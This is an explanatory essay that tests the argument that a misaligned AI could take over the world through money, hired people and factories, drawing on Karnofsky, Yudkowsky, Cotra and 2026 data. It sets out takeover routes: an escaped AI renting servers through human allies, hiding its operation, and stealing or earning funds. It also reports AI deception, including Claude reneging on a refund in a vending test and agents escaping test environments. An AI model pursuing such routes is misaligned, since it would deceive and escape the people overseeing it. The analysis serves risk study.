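# Whether Money and Factories Would Let a Misaligned AI Take Over the World, and How to Judge the Argument

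## What the question means and the terms it needs

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a misaligned AI could take over the world without starting with a robot army, because it could earn or steal money, hire people and order goods from existing factories. They think the AI would keep growing until no government could resist it.

Several words in that claim must mean something stronger in this argument than they do in everyday speech. People loosely say that a company has "taken over" a market, or that a chatbot is "smarter than a human". The definitions below give the stronger meanings.

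### The AI in the argument

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. An AI can have a goal in this sense without having feelings. Holden Karnofsky's *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, published on his blog Cold Takes, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. The program calculated where each possible move might lead and favoured moves that fitted a plan ending in checkmate, so it "aimed" for checkmate. The post then imagines an assistant with a web browser and limited authority to spend from its user's bank account. The user asks it for a great television at a great price. Its possible moves now include writing to sellers, running code and misleading people, and its real aim may differ slightly from the request. For example, it may aim for a high satisfaction score instead of a good television.

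Ordinary training could produce such a gap. Suppose a human judge rewards answers that seem right. A system that learns to say whatever the judge will believe scores as well as an honest one when the judge is right, and better when the judge is wrong.

Human-level AI means an AI that can do any intellectual task a person could do working remotely from a computer. The definition doesn't include manual work or specify how many copies run at once, although much of the supposed danger comes from the number of copies. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky uses a framework from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate that number. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes about 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes about 10^14 operations a second. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16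 seconds, or roughly 300 million years. Equivalently, it could run 300 million copies for a year, which is about 6% of a world working-age population of 5 billion.

The estimated number of copies is inversely proportional to the assumed cost of running each one. If that cost were ten times higher, there would be 30 million copies. The copies would start out on computers that belong to someone else, and they would amount to a single force only if they shared an aim and acted together.

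Superintelligence means an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In Karnofsky's summary, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a system that improves its own design, generates wealth quickly and makes plans no human could devise. Karnofsky thinks the danger does not depend on any of this, and that human-level systems would pose it if there were enough of them. It helps to know which of the two an author means at each point. We can compare what human-level AI could achieve, at least roughly, with what large, well-funded human organisations have achieved, but we have no such comparison for superintelligence. An argument can therefore seem more plausible than it is if it starts with human-level AI and switches to superintelligence when it runs into difficulties.

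### Takeover and the outcomes that resemble it

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems hold decisive power over the world and humans cannot take it back. A related term, decisive strategic advantage, means a lead in power large enough that no rival or coalition could stop its holder. An AI stronger than any single state would still lack this advantage if several states together could defeat it. Either can occur without the other, since the holder of a decisive strategic advantage might not use it, and many AI systems might jointly hold decisive power although none of them had the advantage alone.

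Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Defeat is harsher than takeover as defined here, which also covers a world where people live comfortably but have no say in how it is run.

Takeover is distinct from extinction, because people could survive a takeover as dependants. A catastrophe that killed everyone might also end with no AI in power, because power stations and chip factories would stop without staff unless the AI systems were already self-sufficient, meaning able to maintain and expand their machines without human labour.

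Great influence falls short of takeover for a different reason: others can withdraw it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people use the company's chatbot each week. A product with that reach could plausibly shift opinion or markets, but its owner can still change it or switch it off, and a government can order the owner to do so.

The last thing to distinguish from a takeover is a large disaster. Karnofsky points out that civilisation went through two world wars without seeming to come close to collapse, and he treats AI-driven unemployment and propaganda as real but lesser concerns. An AI that caused many deaths would have shown that it could do damage, but not that it could then hold power against the survivors, which is the harder part.

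People often cite evidence for one of these outcomes as evidence for another. If an AI stole a billion dollars, that would be evidence that AI systems can get money, but of little else. A successful influence campaign would show that people are open to persuasion, which matters for recruiting them, but it wouldn't help answer the military question.

### What authors grant at the outset

Writers on this subject commonly begin by assuming that an AI wants to take over and ask only whether an attempt could succeed. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky asks the reader to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people keep building AI systems that try to overthrow humanity, and to consider what would happen next. It makes sense to ask this first because the motives of AI systems would matter much less if no attempt could work.

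Besides a motive, the premise has the AI systems coordinating with each other, and at several points Karnofsky extends this to the systems that people rely on for help. His answer to the objection that rival AIs would keep one another in check depends on that extension. If all AI systems are on one side, only their total numbers and resources relative to those of humans matter, but any that work for the defenders would add to the human side.

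He discusses the aim itself in the other essay, where he also assumes that developers train powerful AI by trial and error, much as they do now, and take no specific measures against the problem. He says there that estimates of the risk from misaligned AI range from about 1% to about 99%.

The conclusion of an argument built this way is conditional, because it concerns what would happen if AI systems tried to take over. Even if an attempt were certain to succeed, the overall probability of takeover would be no higher than the probability of an attempt.

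### Money as a claim that others must honour

In the first of the argument's seven steps, the AI gets money, which here means a claim on other people's goods and work. A bank balance records what the bank owes the account holder. To exchange it for machine tools or a month of someone's labour, the holder needs the bank to make the payment and a seller to accept it. If the seller takes the payment and delivers nothing, the holder also needs a court.

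Banks can freeze accounts, courts can order seizures, and governments can forbid trade with specific people and firms. Cryptocurrency removes the bank from the payment, but a factory owner must still agree to accept the coins and ship the goods.

Money is therefore most useful to an AI while the people it deals with do not know what it is, or do not mind. Once states treat the AI as an enemy, its bank balance may become worthless within days. Machines already delivered would stay useful for as long as the AI could keep and supply them. The argument holds only if the AI has converted enough money into things that work without anyone's consent before people start refusing to deal with it, and a large bank balance alone does not show that it could.

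Payments by today's AI agents show this dependence on a small scale. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026 to let its agents buy things. In *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, Constantin (2026) reports that the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The payment network issues a substitute card number, so the agent never sees the real one. A fraud system may still reject the payment. United Airlines has said it will block agents from booking tickets, Amazon stops them from buying on its site, and the financial firms Schwab and JPMorgan also block them.

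These refusals apply to agents that a business can recognise as AIs. In Karnofsky's scenario, human allies sign contracts and rent property on the AI's behalf, or the AI signs and wires funds itself. A seller who sees an ordinary customer has no reason to object. The refusals are therefore good evidence that sellers can refuse an AI's money, but weak evidence that they would know when to refuse it.

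### What AI agents can do in December 2026

Agents are strongest at software. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by their "time horizon". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed with a given reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours is predicted to have an even chance of completing a task that would take an expert five hours, however long the agent itself takes.

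The figures have risen fast. In March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In January she had guessed that the best model at the end of the year would reach 24 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays press reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

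Models have done less well at work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research group Epoch AI gave six leading models real tasks from its own work, and Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

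Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated figures are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Part of that gap may come from comparing different kinds of work, but that difference is relevant here because running a business, choosing suppliers and managing staff are more like messy office work than like a software task that a computer can mark. On this evidence, human-level AI, as defined above, has not arrived, though the trend gives little reason to expect a long delay.

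Agents can also shop. On 2 December OpenAI extended its personal agents, called Dots, to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, which closely resembles Karnofsky's imagined assistant, the agent notices that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States can approve purchases by a Dot through the Wallet. Constantin notes that OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over entirely, within limits they set. Agents are still not consistently reliable. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI向全球ChatGPT Plus用户推送智能体Dots，支持自动盯降价与授权付款* (2026), cites ShellBench, a new test of everyday agent tasks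 on which the most advanced models failed more than a third of the time.

Control of robots is at an earlier stage. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested general-purpose language models on ten household and light industrial tasks using a simulated humanoid. For each task, a model had five practice attempts and then faced ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, but none got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack.

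Physical robots are harder to control, although results are improving quickly. The robotics company XDOF ran 16 tasks on two-armed robots, 30 times each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), another Chinese report. On the hardest tasks of a different real-robot test, the best language model finishes one in ten, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in computing charges, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Playground, which sells robot evaluations, calculates that the share would reach about nine in ten within a year at the pace since September, or about a quarter at the slower pace of the past two years. The faster projection is based on only three months of data, which makes it hard to choose between the two.

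## Writing the argument out as separate steps

Writers have made the takeover argument in several forms since 2006. The forms differ in what the AI can do, where it starts and how it gets from a computer to physical power, so an objection that defeats one may not affect another.

### The AI that orders molecules

The best-known early version of the argument is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006), later published as a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI.

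In the story, an AI learns how proteins fold well enough to design molecules that do particular jobs. It emails orders to commercial laboratories and pays, blackmails or deceives someone to get them to assemble what the laboratories deliver. The result is a primitive molecular machine, which the AI uses to build better ones until it has molecular manufacturing, the ability to build complex products molecule by molecule without an ordinary factory. Yudkowsky put the turnaround at about a week from when the AI could solve the folding problem. His AI thinks a million times faster than a person, so a week would give it more than 19,000 years of thinking time, and he allowed that it might find a better plan than his.

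Money hardly matters in this story because the AI needs only enough to pay for a few laboratory orders and one helper. That purchase leads directly to production that can grow. The story ends without an explanation of how the AI would overpower states.

AI has since become good at part of what the story requires. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts protein structures, and biologists now use it routinely. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that biologists acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialised AI tools like AlphaFold. Molecular manufacturing did not follow within a week of AlphaFold's success, and still has not.

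Yudkowsky's timetable makes sense only if protein folding was the main obstacle and an AI that could solve it had little left to learn. Given this history, that now looks wrong. Predicting a protein's shape is also a different task from the one his AI faced, which was to find new molecules that would do a given job.

A defender can reply that Yudkowsky was describing a general agent, better than people at everything, and that protein folding was just one problem it solved on the way. AlphaFold has no aims and cannot plan an experiment or hire an assistant. The reply is correct, and it makes AlphaFold's history weak evidence about superintelligence. But it also removes most of the story's detail, because if solving protein folding isn't enough to give the AI its factory, the AI has to complete the remaining steps using its general ability, and there is no explanation in the story of how it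 would.

### From molecules to money

MIRI wanted more than one scenario for how an AI on an internet-connected computer might end up "controlling substantial physical resources, or having substantial manufacturing ability", and asked readers for ideas in *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, which was online by June 2014. It preferred scenarios that used only technology ordinary scientists expected within 15 years.

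Some readers objected to the request itself. One said that a useful answer needed pages of assumptions first, covering the level of technology, the energy and computing power the AI required, and its motives, because without them anyone could write any story. Another parodied Yudkowsky's plot by setting it in 1920. An AI does arithmetic over the telephone, no human clerk can compete, and it takes over the world by handling the accounts of every large company. The commenter meant that ordinary products eventually do such jobs without any AI. Protein prediction has also become an ordinary tool, so an AI that relied on it today would face many people who have it too.

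One commenter suggested that an AI could get its resources legally by running a company that benefited greatly from extra intelligence. Suppose Google's founders had stumbled on an AI that invented their search algorithm and their business model. The company would take years to grow, but an AI that expected people to destroy it if they discovered it would have reason to prefer the slow route.

Another commenter asked how such a company would get past competition law, and pointed out that a chief executive has power only within the role, so an AI in that job could negotiate a merger but could not hire scientists and tell them to make banned weapons. The reply was that an AI running Google could buy up robot manufacturers without giving a reason, and outsiders would invent one. Both points can be true, because the head of a company can buy a lot without explanation as long as each purchase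 looks like something a company would do.

In another early online discussion, a participant argued that earning money is as good a way to accumulate power as breaking into computers, and probably better. A second said the idea of an AI with a big bank account hiring people to buy equipment and build things was interesting science fiction but unlikely. A third thought the hard part would be using the money, because a company that creates new technology needs real staff, feedback and years of work. On this view, an AI could not build a new Intel or Apple without its developers noticing.

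These exchanges already contain most of the present argument. The AI's main task is now to get money and hire people, which Yudkowsky's story barely needs, and production growth depends more on management than on chemistry.

### Copies in place of superintelligence

In 2022, Karnofsky published a version of the argument on Cold Takes that relies on the number of AI copies instead of superintelligence. The computation used to train the AI could run 300 million copies of it for a year. That would be more than 1,000 times the number of people who work at Intel or Google, and more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and research how to run more copies on the hardware they had.

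Both of Karnofsky's inputs come from Cotra's report, with adjustments for an AI that arrives fairly early, around 2036. He notes that the report's central values would have given an even larger population.

Training runs are still far smaller than he assumed. The largest that Epoch AI lists, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, one two-thousandth of the 10^30 he assumed. If running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second, as he assumed, the same amount of computation could run one copy for 5 × 10^12 seconds, or about 160,000 copies for a year. That is closer to the staff of one large company than to 6% of the world's workforce.

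But a single training run uses only part of the computing power that exists. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many agents all the new chips could run. They project shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, from 2025 through 2027. From these they work out how many top-end chips manufacturers could make, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents using the most capable models. Because agents can work nights and weekends, Li and Bye calculate that they could work as many hours a week as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

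Karnofsky's copies also run without a break, so his 300 million should be compared with the 33 to 171 million. Chips made by the end of 2027 could therefore run between a ninth and a little over half of his number, nine years before his date. These figures go out of date quickly. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew much faster than raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold.

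The answer depends heavily on what counts as one worker, even for a single company at about the same time. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, put the number at about 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It divides the tokens (fragments of words) that OpenAI's models produced each day, about 19 trillion, by the tokens that a day of human work would take. If human thinking amounts to 240,000 tokens a day, there were 80 million workers. Using the number of tokens that OpenAI's GPT-5 needed for METR's software tasks gives between 2.4 and 24 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's gives only about 100,000.

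Others have also estimated, as Karnofsky did, how many copies of a model could run on the computing power used to train it. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expects that the resources used to train a model will be enough to run millions of instances of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from 2025, predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed, using 6% of its computing power.

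None of these counts measures skill, and today's agents still fall short of human-level AI at work that calls for judgment. Large numbers of agents may also achieve less than their count suggests. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that running many agents in parallel makes AI dramatically more capable. In a July 2026 report summarised by Epoch AI, Phil Trammell similarly argues that the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining work may limit what millions of virtual researchers achieve.

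Karnofsky acknowledges that most of a large population of AIs would run in a few concentrated places, which people could shut down if they saw the threat. So the AIs would need what Cold Takes calls an "AI headquarters", property they control where they can run servers and factories, do research and build military equipment. Human allies could rent it, and since it would officially belong to people, the authorities might not notice it. The AIs would then use it to earn money, buy more property and computing power, and build more factories. In time, like some small countries today, they might have enough destructive power to make states hesitate to attack.

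Karnofsky also considers a world that deliberately runs human-level AI on only a tiny share of its computers. The danger is that a single AI escapes, makes a few copies of itself, recruits a few people and starts earning money. To outsiders, the operation might look like a group of people renting servers to trade on financial markets. He describes this world using the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere", because anyone who could rent enough computing power could create many more AIs.

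The final stage has little detail in both worlds. Karnofsky lists robots building military equipment among several things the AIs might do, and says that a large enough population of them could overpower civilisation. He doesn't work out how many factories that would take, or how long. Shulman has gone further, with an argument about converting car factories to make robots.

### How capable the AI is and where it starts

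Yudkowsky has since returned to the subject with Nate Soares in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its online supplement, *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization* answers the objection that taking over the world requires a civilisation. They argue that a company can copy a trained AI onto as many computers as it has, so a population that took humans centuries to grow could appear in minutes. They guess that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025, but they put little weight on the number, since a superintelligence could be far more capable than any person. They also guess that a superintelligence would use people's computers, robots and factories until it could do without people, but they don't explain who would let it use them.

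A recent online defence of this view offers money as the missing step. Its author says a superintelligence could earn or steal vast sums within days or weeks, break into nearly every computer system, and then hire, bribe, trick or threaten people into working for it. The author admits not having thought very hard about the strategy, and does not calculate where such sums would come from.

In the argument that followed, an opponent granted that the AI was a misaligned superintelligence but said it would still depend on human industry, since its power supply would fail within weeks if society stopped working. The opponent had overlooked the defender's assumption that the AI had its own solar panels. On realising this, the opponent agreed that such an AI could rebuild industry, though slowly and with difficulty.

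To avoid this confusion, anyone judging the argument should settle its assumptions, starting with how capable the AI is, before testing any step. The comparison with large human organisations suits human-level AI, but for a superintelligence it gives at best a lower limit on what the AI could do.

The judge must also specify where the AI starts. An AI that starts alone, having escaped or gone unnoticed, owns nothing and has to get money, and everything money buys, without attracting attention. An AI that companies and governments have already deployed across the economy may not need to buy anything, because people have put it in charge of their accounts, machines and perhaps weapons.

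Ajeya Cotra's current version of the argument starts from deployment. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, quotes her account, in which rogue agents gradually gain full control of an AI company and of the development of future AI systems. By then governments and militaries may depend completely on those systems, which would allow the agents to seize power. Steckler thinks recent incidents in which agents escaped their test environments and hacked companies deserve serious concern, but he doubts that they foreshadow the military overthrow of governments, which he considers much harder than many writers suggest.

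A lone AI may be hard to find but has few copies and little equipment, while deployed AIs are numerous and well equipped but their owners can watch what they do. An author who gives the AI both secrecy and resources must explain how it moved from the first situation to the second. Karnofsky's headquarters is an attempt to explain this.

### The seven steps

For an AI that starts alone, the money-and-factories argument consists of seven claims, all of which must be true for the takeover to succeed.

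1. **The AI gets money.** It earns or steals enough to pay for the later steps.
2. **It keeps control of the money.** Banks, courts, thieves and its own human partners leave it enough, for long enough, to spend.
3. **It hires people.** They do the physical and legal work that it cannot do, and they go on doing it even if they begin to suspect who employs them.
4. **It obtains production that can grow.** It may begin with contract manufacturing, which means paying an existing factory to build goods to the customer's design. But some of those goods must be machines that make more machines, or output will stay at whatever the AI can afford to order.
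5. **It turns output into power over states.** Its equipment, or the dependence of others on what it makes, must be enough to defeat or deter governments acting together.
6. **It chooses to try.** An AI that could do all of this has goals that lead it to attempt it.
7. **Nobody stops it in time.** Developers, companies, governments and other AIs fail to notice, or notice and fail to act, until it is too late.

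The steps are numbered in the order in which they need defending, not the order in which they would happen. The AI would first choose to try to take over, and people could stop it at any point after that.

The published versions go through these steps unevenly:

| Version | AI's abilities | Where it starts | What it leaves unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2006 | Superintelligence | Alone | Where the money comes from; how molecular manufacturing defeats states |
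| The business proposal in *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* | Enough to run a very successful company | Alone, or inside a company | How a company's production becomes independent of its staff, and then power over states |
| Cold Takes, many AIs | Human-level | Deployed | The scale and speed of production; how it defeats states |
| Cold Takes, few AIs | Human-level | Alone | How rented servers and a few allies lead to factories |
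| *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization* | Superintelligence | Not specified | Money, hiring and access to existing machines |
| Cotra, as Steckler quotes her | Increasingly capable agents | Deployed | How the dependence of governments turns into control over them |

Evidence against a step weakens only the versions of the argument that need that step. If banks proved excellent at freezing an AI's accounts, that would badly weaken Karnofsky's case of the lone AI but barely affect Cotra's. Her version needs companies and militaries to hand over a great deal of control voluntarily, so it would suffer much more if militaries refused.

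### Objections to the scenarios

A critic in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, examined scenarios by Cotra, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky. In Cotra's, an earlier scenario, many copies of a single research model fit decades of innovation into months. The critic thought all three writers skipped practical questions about research, manufacturing and managing people.

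The critic doubted that more minds would speed up research proportionally. By the critic's figures, the number of academic articles published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, with no obvious acceleration in science or the economy. An AI's mastery of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself is not good evidence for these scenarios either. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so an AI can learn it by playing a copy of itself, but a scientist cannot learn chemistry that way.

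A respondent pointed to industries in which prices fall predictably as effort accumulates, and argued that AIs would exchange ideas much faster than people do. They also thought that great intelligence could replace much of the experimenting. Video game speedrunners, for example, finish far sooner than good ordinary players, even without using glitches, because they know exactly what to do. But the comparison works best for things someone already understands. Speedrunners become fast by finishing the same game many times, while an AI designing a new kind of factory would be on its first attempt.

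The objection about manufacturing applies to two steps, growing production and turning it into power over states. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. New technology needs precise equipment, particular materials, repeated tests and tacit knowledge, which workers gain from practice and nobody has written down. These examples are strong evidence against a scenario that needs new weapons within weeks, but weaker evidence against one in which the AI orders more of what factories already make, because the designs, tools and trained workers already exist.

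The critic still doubted whether an AI could inspire through text and video the loyalty that Napoleon and Genghis Khan won through presence, speech and personal success. If it used a human front man, it would depend on that person to keep the others loyal. The respondent answered that people have often ruled through figureheads, and that AIs would learn social skills from the whole internet and from conversations with millions of people.

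Both sides set the requirement higher than the version of the argument based on money does. Companies get hundreds of thousands of people to work every day by paying them, without inspiring devotion. An AI could do the same for ordinary jobs, and would need loyalty mainly when the work became dangerous or its employees learned what they were working for. But it would then depend on its money, which a government can freeze. The critic noted that if the AI held its own territory to escape that, other states could blockade and sanction it. Even Vladimir Putin, who controls an established state, has struggled to impose his will on his neighbours.

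## Checking how much money an AI could get and what it would buy

An AI that relied on wages to keep its workforce would need a large income and would have to protect it from anyone who could take it. These are the first two of the seven steps. Writers who defend these steps usually suggest that the AI would trade on financial markets, sell its work or inventions, or steal. People have made billions of dollars in each of these ways, but AI systems acting for themselves have so far made very little.

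### Earning money

The company Andon Labs tests whether AI models can run a business by giving them a simulated vending machine for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the model manages stock, prices and daily fees, and deals with suppliers who try to exploit it, late deliveries and refund requests. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs.

TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reported that in one round, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made $3,591, Google's Gemini 3 made $5,478 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 made $8,017. Claude saved money by promising a customer a refund and then not paying it. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported that Claude Opus 5 finished with $11,182 in a version where rival models ran competing machines and could email each other.

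In a trial described by Futurism, one older AI agent ran a real kiosk in a newspaper's offices and another acted as its chief executive. They started with $1,000 and ruined the business by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

These tests show whether a model can keep making sensible decisions over a long period. They are little help in estimating the most an AI could earn, because one vending machine can sell only a limited number of snacks, even with a perfect manager.

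The revenue of AI companies is a better guide to what people will pay for an AI's work. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. All of that money belongs to the company, not to its Claude models.

Supplying the work also cost about as much as customers paid for it. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion, which left an operating loss of $567 million. Excluding stock-based pay and charges for a charitable scheme, the company made an operating profit of about $2.6 billion, a margin of 15%. An AI that rented computers and sold its work would face similar computing bills. It could save on salaries and on research into new models, but it would lack a reputation, sales staff and long-term computing contracts, and it would compete with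 the company that made it.

Inventions could pay better than hourly work. But an invention earns little until someone has tested it, manufactured it and found buyers, so the AI would have to wait and would probably need a partner with a factory.

Trading requires money to start with, and the profits don't keep growing in proportion to the amount invested, because buying an underpriced share pushes its price up and removes the opportunity. Fund managers can grow much faster by attracting other people's savings. One participant in an online discussion of this problem gave the example of BlackRock, whose assets under management grew into the trillions. But those assets belong to its clients, and the firm keeps only its fees.

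### Stealing money

In late October 2026, thieves took more than $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). Binance replaced the stolen coins from its own reserves.

If human hackers can steal that much in one attack, an AI with at least their skill could presumably do the same. That supports some defenders' claim that an AI could get very large sums within days, but it's much weaker evidence that an AI could keep doing it. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis, whose figures Greig reports, puts the average loss per North Korean attack in 2026 at $185 million. It attributes more than $13 billion in losses since 2021 to suspected North Korean hacks. On those figures, North Korea averaged a little over $2 billion a year, after years of working at this.

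The thieves also lost the use of much of what they took. By 22 November, companies had frozen $2.85 billion of it, and another $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). The thieves could therefore still spend at most about $3.45 billion.

### What the money would buy

World military spending was $2,887 billion in 2025, and the United States spent $954 billion of that, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026).

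We can estimate the price of an advanced chip factory from the plans of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. It is investing another $100 billion in Arizona to build four more facilities, according to NIST, an agency of the US Commerce Department. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* describes all four as factories for chips of the 2-nanometre generation or later, so the average price is $25 billion. TSMC's earlier plan for three factories came to more than $65 billion, or about $22 billion each, according to NIST's *TSMC Arizona*.

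No government publishes a standard price for an AI data centre. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the cost of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at $32 billion.

| Item | Price | Share covered by the whole Binance theft ($6.3 billion) | Share covered by the part not frozen ($3.45 billion) | Share covered by Anthropic's quarterly revenue ($17 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
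| World military spending, 2025 | $2,887 billion | 0.22% | 0.12% | 0.59% |
| US military spending, 2025 | $954 billion | 0.66% | 0.36% | 1.8% |
| One advanced chip factory | $25 billion | 25% | 14% | 68% |
| One large AI data centre | $32 billion | 20% | 11% | 53% |

The last column compares three months of revenue with a full year of military spending. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in $68 billion in a year, or 2.4% of the world's annual military spending. The best vending business would have to run for about 2.2 million years to pay for one chip factory.

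So the largest theft on record would pay for a quarter of one factory. The Binance haul would also cover about 1% of the cost of rebuilding the 99 AI data centres in Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, which have a total capacity of 20.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical cost of close to $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, so rebuilding all 99 would cost roughly $600 billion.

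Countries with small military budgets look less secure by this measure. The thieves briefly held three times what Nigeria spent on its military in 2025 ($2.1 billion) and 25 times what Guyana spent ($248 million). But SIPRI's figures include salaries and running costs, and one year's budget leaves out the weapons and trained soldiers a country already has.

A defender could reasonably say that the AI doesn't need to match any of these totals at the start, only to have enough to begin growing, and that a few billion dollars would pay tens of thousands of people for a year. The argument then depends on how fast the money would grow.

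### How long it would take to catch up

In *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, Xu works out an example based on interviews with Shulman. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means roughly human-level AI.) A company called Alpha spends a trillion dollars training an AI called Alice, and Alice escapes by copying itself onto the internet. Alpha starts with between 100 and a million times Alice's resources.

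Xu compares Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million, one ten-thousandth of what the fund has. Even if the employee cheats and grows the money faster than the fund does, catching up takes a long time.

Suppose the rival has R times as much as the newcomer, and the newcomer gains on the rival by a factor of m each year. After t years the rival has R ÷ m^t times as much. The two are equal when m^t = R, which gives

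t = ln R ÷ ln m.

If the starting gap R is 10,000 and m is 2, the time is 9.21 ÷ 0.69, or about 13 years, which is Xu's answer. The time would be about 7 years if R were 100 and about 20 years if R were a million.

The catch-up time is much more sensitive to m than to R. Xu says the employee's wealth grows at twice the fund's yearly rate, but the 13-year figure is correct only if the employee's wealth doubles relative to the fund's every year. One reader pointed out that this is very different from earning twice the return. If the fund earns 5% a year and the employee earns 10%, m is only 1.10 ÷ 1.05, or 1.048, and catching up takes about 198 years. If m were 10, it would take four years.

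Could an AI gain on its rivals that quickly? Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year. A newcomer whose resources grew at that rate would close a 10,000-fold gap in under four years if the rival's didn't grow. Anthropic's growth then slowed to 47% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year, and at that rate closing the gap would take about six years. But revenue is not wealth, and Anthropic could raise money openly from investors and buy computing power under its own name, neither of which an AI in hiding could do without help.

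The formula also leaves out any reaction from the rival. Over 13 years, or even four, Alpha could improve its own AI, sue, or ask a government to act. A long catch-up time therefore also makes the takeover less likely.

### Know-how that is worth more than cash

Xu argues that the hedge-fund comparison leaves out most of what the employee took. The fund's value comes partly from its secret trading strategies, which the employee knows. Xu suggests that this knowledge makes the employee's share closer to 10% of the fund's wealth than to 0.01%. If the fund starts out 10 times as wealthy as the employee instead of 10,000 times, an employee whose relative wealth doubles every year would catch up in about three years.

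Alice is in an even better position because it is the product. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Another company with Alice's weights and the computers to run them could offer the same service as Alpha.

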